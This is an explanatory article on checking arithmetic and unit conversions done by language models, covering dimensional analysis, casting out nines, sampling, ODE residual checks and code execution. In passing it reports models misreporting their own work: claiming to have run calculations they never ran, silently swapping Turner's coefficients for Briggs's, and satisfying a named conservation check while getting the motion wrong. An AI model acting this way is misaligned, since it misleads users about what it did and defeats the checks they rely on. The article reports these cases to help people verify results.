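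Comparing totals can reveal both faults at once. The seven weights add up to 734 pounds, or 332.94 kg with the official factor. The model's six answers add up to 271.65 kg, which is 61.29 kg too low. The missing item F accounts for 59.87 kg of the gap and the wrong factor for 1.41 kg (the remaining 0.01 kg is due to rounding). The total doesn't show where the errors are, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

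### Converting back

Dividing item D's 49.95 kg by 0.45 returns the original 111 pounds, because the division undoes the multiplication. Dividing by 0.45359 gives 110.1 pounds, almost a pound too low. A reverse check therefore needs a factor from an independent source, such as NIST's table. A model that converts its answer back may well reuse the factor from its own row and miss the error.

The result should also be compared with the user's original list. If the model had misread 117 pounds as 111, converting back correctly would return 111, which matches the model's copy but not the user's list.

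Goldsmith offers a script, *unit-check*, that automates a similar test. It searches a text for unit conversions, recomputes them from fixed constants and flags any that differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Goldsmith suggests 0.5% for general logistics and 0.05% for compliance work. Either setting would flag 0.45, which is 0.79% too low.

But his imagined pallet would pass at 0.5%, because the rounded factor made its weight only 0.21% too low. The script has a separate mode for errors that cross a limit, which would flag the pallet. Neither mode can recompute a conversion that the text leaves out.

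### Checking the units

*Dimensional analysis* treats units as factors that can cancel:

111 lb × 0.45359 kg/lb = 50.35 kg

The pounds cancel and leave kilograms. If the model had divided by mistake, the result would be 244.7 lb²/kg, which isn't a weight.

This check would have exposed the mixed units in the 2023 beam calculation, where two errors nearly cancelled. Using feet instead of inches made the sag 12³ = 1,728 times too small, and using pounds instead of thousands of pounds made it 1,000 times too large. With the units written out, the feet and inches don't cancel. Checking only that the answer is a length would miss this, because feet and inches both measure length.

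Dimensional analysis can't detect a wrong factor that has the right units. In 111 lb × 0.45 kg/lb = 49.95 kg, the pounds cancel just as they would with the correct factor.

It can miss a wrong formula for the same reason. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, asked models how high a layer of humid air must rise before fog forms. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off, and two configurations of a Qwen model took the gap between the air's temperature and its dew point, about 6.08 degrees, and divided it by the rate at which rising air cools:

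6.08 K ÷ 9.8 K/km ≈ 0.62 km

The units are right, but the dew point also falls as the air rises, by about 2 degrees per kilometre. The gap between the air temperature and the dew point therefore closes at only about 8 degrees per kilometre, and the correct height is 0.763 km.

### Casting out nines and the test modulo 11

Two old pencil-and-paper tests check a multiplication without repeating it. They compare remainders, which works because the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of the numbers multiplied.

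*Casting out nines* uses division by 9. Because 10, 100 and every other power of ten leave a remainder of 1, a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. For Grok's conversion of Luxembourg's income into yen, 140,941 × 146, the steps are:

1. The digits of 140,941 add up to 19, then 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1.
2. The digits of 146 add up to 11, then 1 + 1 = 2.
3. The product must therefore leave 1 × 2 = 2.

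The *test modulo 11* compares remainders after division by 11. Because 10 is one less than 11, alternately adding and subtracting a number's digits, starting with the last one, gives a result with the same remainder as the number itself. For 146 this gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and for 140,941 it gives 9. Their product must leave a remainder of 5, as 9 × 3 = 27 does.

| Proposed product | Remainder after division by 9 (should be 2) | Remainder after division by 11 (should be 5) |
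|---|---|---|
| Grok's answer, 20,577,186 | 0 | 3 |
| The developer's "correction", 21,891,386 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct product, 20,577,386 | 2 | 5 |

Casting out nines catches the error in Grok's answer but misses the one in the developer's, because the developer's answer is too high by 1,314,000, a multiple of nine. Checking modulo 11 catches both errors.

Casting out nines would miss about one in nine random errors, the test modulo 11 about one in 11, and the two together about one in 99. But real errors aren't random. For example, swapping two different neighbouring digits changes a number by a multiple of nine, so casting out nines never detects it, while the test modulo 11 always does.

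Casting out nines also misses the misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues found in long additions, because moving a number one place to the left adds nine times its value. The earlier example, 5,679,006 instead of 679,011, passes the test modulo 11 as well, because the shifted number, 555,555, happens to be a multiple of 11.

Either test would have caught the error in Goldsmith's invoice, because the model's total was off by 10,002 cents, which is not a multiple of 9 or 11.

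The tests are less useful for unit conversions, where anyone with a calculator may as well repeat the multiplication. They ignore the decimal point, so casting out nines can't detect an answer that is ten or a thousand times too large. They also require an unrounded product. With the official factor, item D comes to exactly 50.34875307 kg, and casting out nines would reject the correctly rounded answer, 50.35. It would accept 49.95, because that is the exact product of 111 and the rounded factor 0.45.

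### Spot checks

Suppose 6 rows in a table of 200 are wrong, and a reader recomputes 10 rows chosen at random. The first row is right with probability 194/200. If it is, 193 of the remaining 199 rows are right, and so on. The chance that all ten are right is

(194/200) × (193/199) × … × (185/191) ≈ 0.73

The reader finds at least one wrong row only about 27% of the time. The reader needs to check 22 rows for that chance to pass 50%, and 78 rows for it to pass 95%.

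If the model's method drifts to a new factor and stays there, the last row will be wrong whenever any row is, so that row is the best one to check first. If it is wrong, checking the middle row shows which half contains the switch. Repeating this halving finds the first wrong row in at most eight more checks. This method fails if the model later returns to the original factor.

The reader could also recompute the rows near a limit. An error of less than 1% can change a label only if the result is within about 1% of the limit, so for a 50 kg limit these are the weights between 49.5 and 50.5 kg. In the constructed table, only item D is in that range.

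A reader cannot find a dropped row by sampling the output, because the row is not there. Sampling the input list could reveal that F is missing, but matching all the labels between input and output is quicker and certain to find it.

### An audit of differential equations

Some calculations have neither a single factor to compare nor a list of items to match. An *ordinary differential equation* (ODE) describes how fast something changes, and solving it numerically means working out its path over time. Rushdi (2026), in *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, examined paths produced by six frontier models and proposed two checks that don't require the true solution:

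- The *conservation residual*, R, measures how far a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy, drifts along the path.
- *Step consistency*, S, measures whether each short stretch of the path satisfies the equation.

A mass on a spring illustrates the difference. With suitable units, its position x changes at the rate v, and its velocity v changes at the rate −x. If it starts at rest at x = 1, then x = cos t and v = −sin t, so x² + v², which is proportional to the energy, always equals 1.

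| Path | Does x² + v² stay at 1? | Does each step satisfy the equation? |
|---|---|---|
| x = cos t, v = −sin t (correct) | yes | yes |
| x = cos 1.1t, v = −sin 1.1t (10% too fast) | yes | no |
| x = 1, v = 0 at all times (never moves) | yes | no |
| x and v grow without limit | no | no |

The three wrong paths correspond to the kinds of failure that Rushdi reports. The mass that moves too fast shows *phase drift*. When the true mass has completed five cycles, this one is at the opposite end of its swing, but its energy is exactly right. The motionless mass shows *trivial-invariant collapse*, in which a path conserves the right quantity without following the equation. The last path shows *catastrophic divergence* and is the only one of the three that R catches here.

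*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. It treats conservation tests as coarser versions of a test against the equation itself, so they discard information that the full test keeps.

Rushdi found that ranking each model's solutions by S gave a similar order to ranking them by their true errors. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. This makes S useful for choosing among one model's attempts, but the correlation doesn't show how large the error in any attempt is.

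A path can also satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be far from the true solution. Suppose x grows at a rate equal to itself and starts at 0, so it should stay at 0. An error of 0.001 at the start grows to about 22 by time 10, even though every later step is correct. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that solve more complex equations, likewise warns that a lower residual doesn't guarantee a lower error. S also can't detect a wrong equation if the check uses that same equation.

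When prompted to preserve the conserved quantity, some models produced paths that did so but moved incorrectly. It is therefore safer not to tell the model which check will follow. Repeating a prompt can also matter, because one good run doesn't mean the next will be good. Some models' errors varied more than a thousandfold across identical prompts.

*SciML Agents* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by having the model write a program that calls established numerical methods, instead of writing out the solution itself.

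### Accuracy with and without code

Running code is the strongest routine remedy for arithmetic errors. A program applies the factor written in it to every row and doesn't lose a carry in a long multiplication. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the computed result exact by construction, though programs still round decimals.

The gain depends on what makes the task hard. Ran and colleagues gave models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science and compared working in prose with writing a Python program that the researchers then ran.

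| Model | Correct with code | Correct in prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning on | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning off | 79.4% | 80.3% |

Code raised scores by at most three points and slightly lowered them in two configurations. But the marking accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one, so a table that used 0.45 throughout would have received full marks. The results therefore provide little evidence about how many small arithmetic errors code prevents.

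Code made more difference when a calculation had to be repeated until the answer stopped changing. One problem asked for a particle's diameter, but the formula included a correction that depended on the diameter. A program can test a value, narrow the range and try again a hundred times. In one run where it worked in prose instead of code, GPT-5.5 without reasoning stopped after a single pass and answered 178.7 nanometres instead of 151.6. With reasoning on, it got 151.7 in prose too.

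The benefit is clearer on pure arithmetic. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that a calculator usually eliminated errors in long multiplications when the model used it successfully. *BeyondBench* (2025) tested nine models with different tools. A calculator improved performance by 12.6% on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Code worked better than a calculator for finding prime numbers, which requires many repeated tests.

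A model that has been relying on code may be unable to continue without it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) switched off code execution partway through a symbolic task but left the earlier work in the input. Two Qwen models then got the next step right in at most 0.4% of attempts, about the rate expected from guessing.

### How often models skip the calculator

A calculator can't help if the model doesn't use it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without tools. They counted a calculator as necessary for a model on any problem it got wrong at least once. Then they offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

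| Model | Used the calculator when necessary | Used it when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on about 70% to 75% of the problems they couldn't solve reliably. The smallest model used it more often on problems it could solve alone.

Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal values, and the probes could often detect when a tool was necessary, even if the model didn't call one. In most mismatches between the need for a tool and its use, the model's action didn't follow this internal signal.

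Larger models also skip tools. In tests by Wu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b used a calculator on 31% of a set of word problems with large numbers, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model used one on 5%. *WebChoreArena* (2025) offered agents a web calculator for 215 tasks. GPT-5 almost never used it, while Claude Sonnet 4 used it fairly often, frequently for sums that didn't need it. Overall performance barely changed. The newest models may need a calculator less for short products, since three of them made no errors in *LLM Mental Math*.

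Models don't always skip tool calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that six open models made roughly one to two tool calls per task by default, including on easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, but most models also dropped calls that hard tasks needed. When the researchers asked two Llama models to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the models often described a plan to call one but never made a valid call. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

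A model can also call a calculator and still get the answer wrong. On Wu and colleagues' word problems, Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator 97% of the time and scored 2%. When the researchers limited calculator use to 20% of the problems, the model's score rose to 14%. They report that its use of the calculator often failed even on problems where it needed one.

For a table that matters, a user should explicitly ask for a program and look for the software's own record that the program ran. Ran and colleagues found ten responses in which a model claimed to have run a calculation that it hadn't. All ten came from smaller models, but they searched only for certain wording and could have missed other cases.

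### The factor, the input rows and the program

A program can do exact arithmetic with a wrong number. If it contains a wrong factor such as 0.45, it uses that factor in every row, so the reader won't see a change in ratios that might have revealed the error. The user can catch the error by comparing the program's factor with the one in an official table.

The program's input needs to be checked against the original list, just as the final table does. Item F is a particular risk because its weight, "9 stone 6 lb", isn't a single number. A program that skips any weight it can't read would drop F and convert the other six correctly.

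Checking a program requires reading the code, because the model's description of it can be wrong. Ran and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, to calculate the spread of a pollution plume using Turner's coefficients, a standard set. The model reported using them but calculated with a different set, Briggs's. This isn't method drift, because nothing changed partway through the calculation, but it shows a recent model substituting a method without disclosing it. Running the code didn't prevent the substitution, but the written program made it possible to see.

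In another problem, a Qwen model correctly wrote a law with its minus sign in a comment, then omitted the sign from the line that did the calculation. Across all configurations tested on this problem, 14 of 18 code runs and 6 of 18 prose runs kept the sign.

Ran and colleagues also describe two useful tests for the reference programs behind their answer key. One looks for answers typed directly into the code. The other changes an input and checks whether the output responds. For the weight table, a user could do the following:

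1. Enter 1 pound, which should return 0.45359237, the factor itself.
2. Change item D from 111 to 222 pounds, which should double its result.
3. Put the same weight in the first and last rows, which should give identical results.
4. Enter a weight that isn't a number, which should produce a visible error.

Comparing programs written by several models is less reliable. On one gravity problem, 27 of 48 runs across 16 configurations returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have chosen it.

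More complex programs, such as simulations, need a more detailed comparison. A simulation can run without an error message and still solve a different problem from the one the user posed. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) reconstructs the equations and starting conditions that the program actually contains, so that they can be compared with an expert's version.

Errors can also enter at the last step, when the model writes its reply. Some of Gemini's remaining mistakes in the addition tests came from miscopying a program's output, so it is safer to use the figures in the file the program wrote than those in the model's retyped table.
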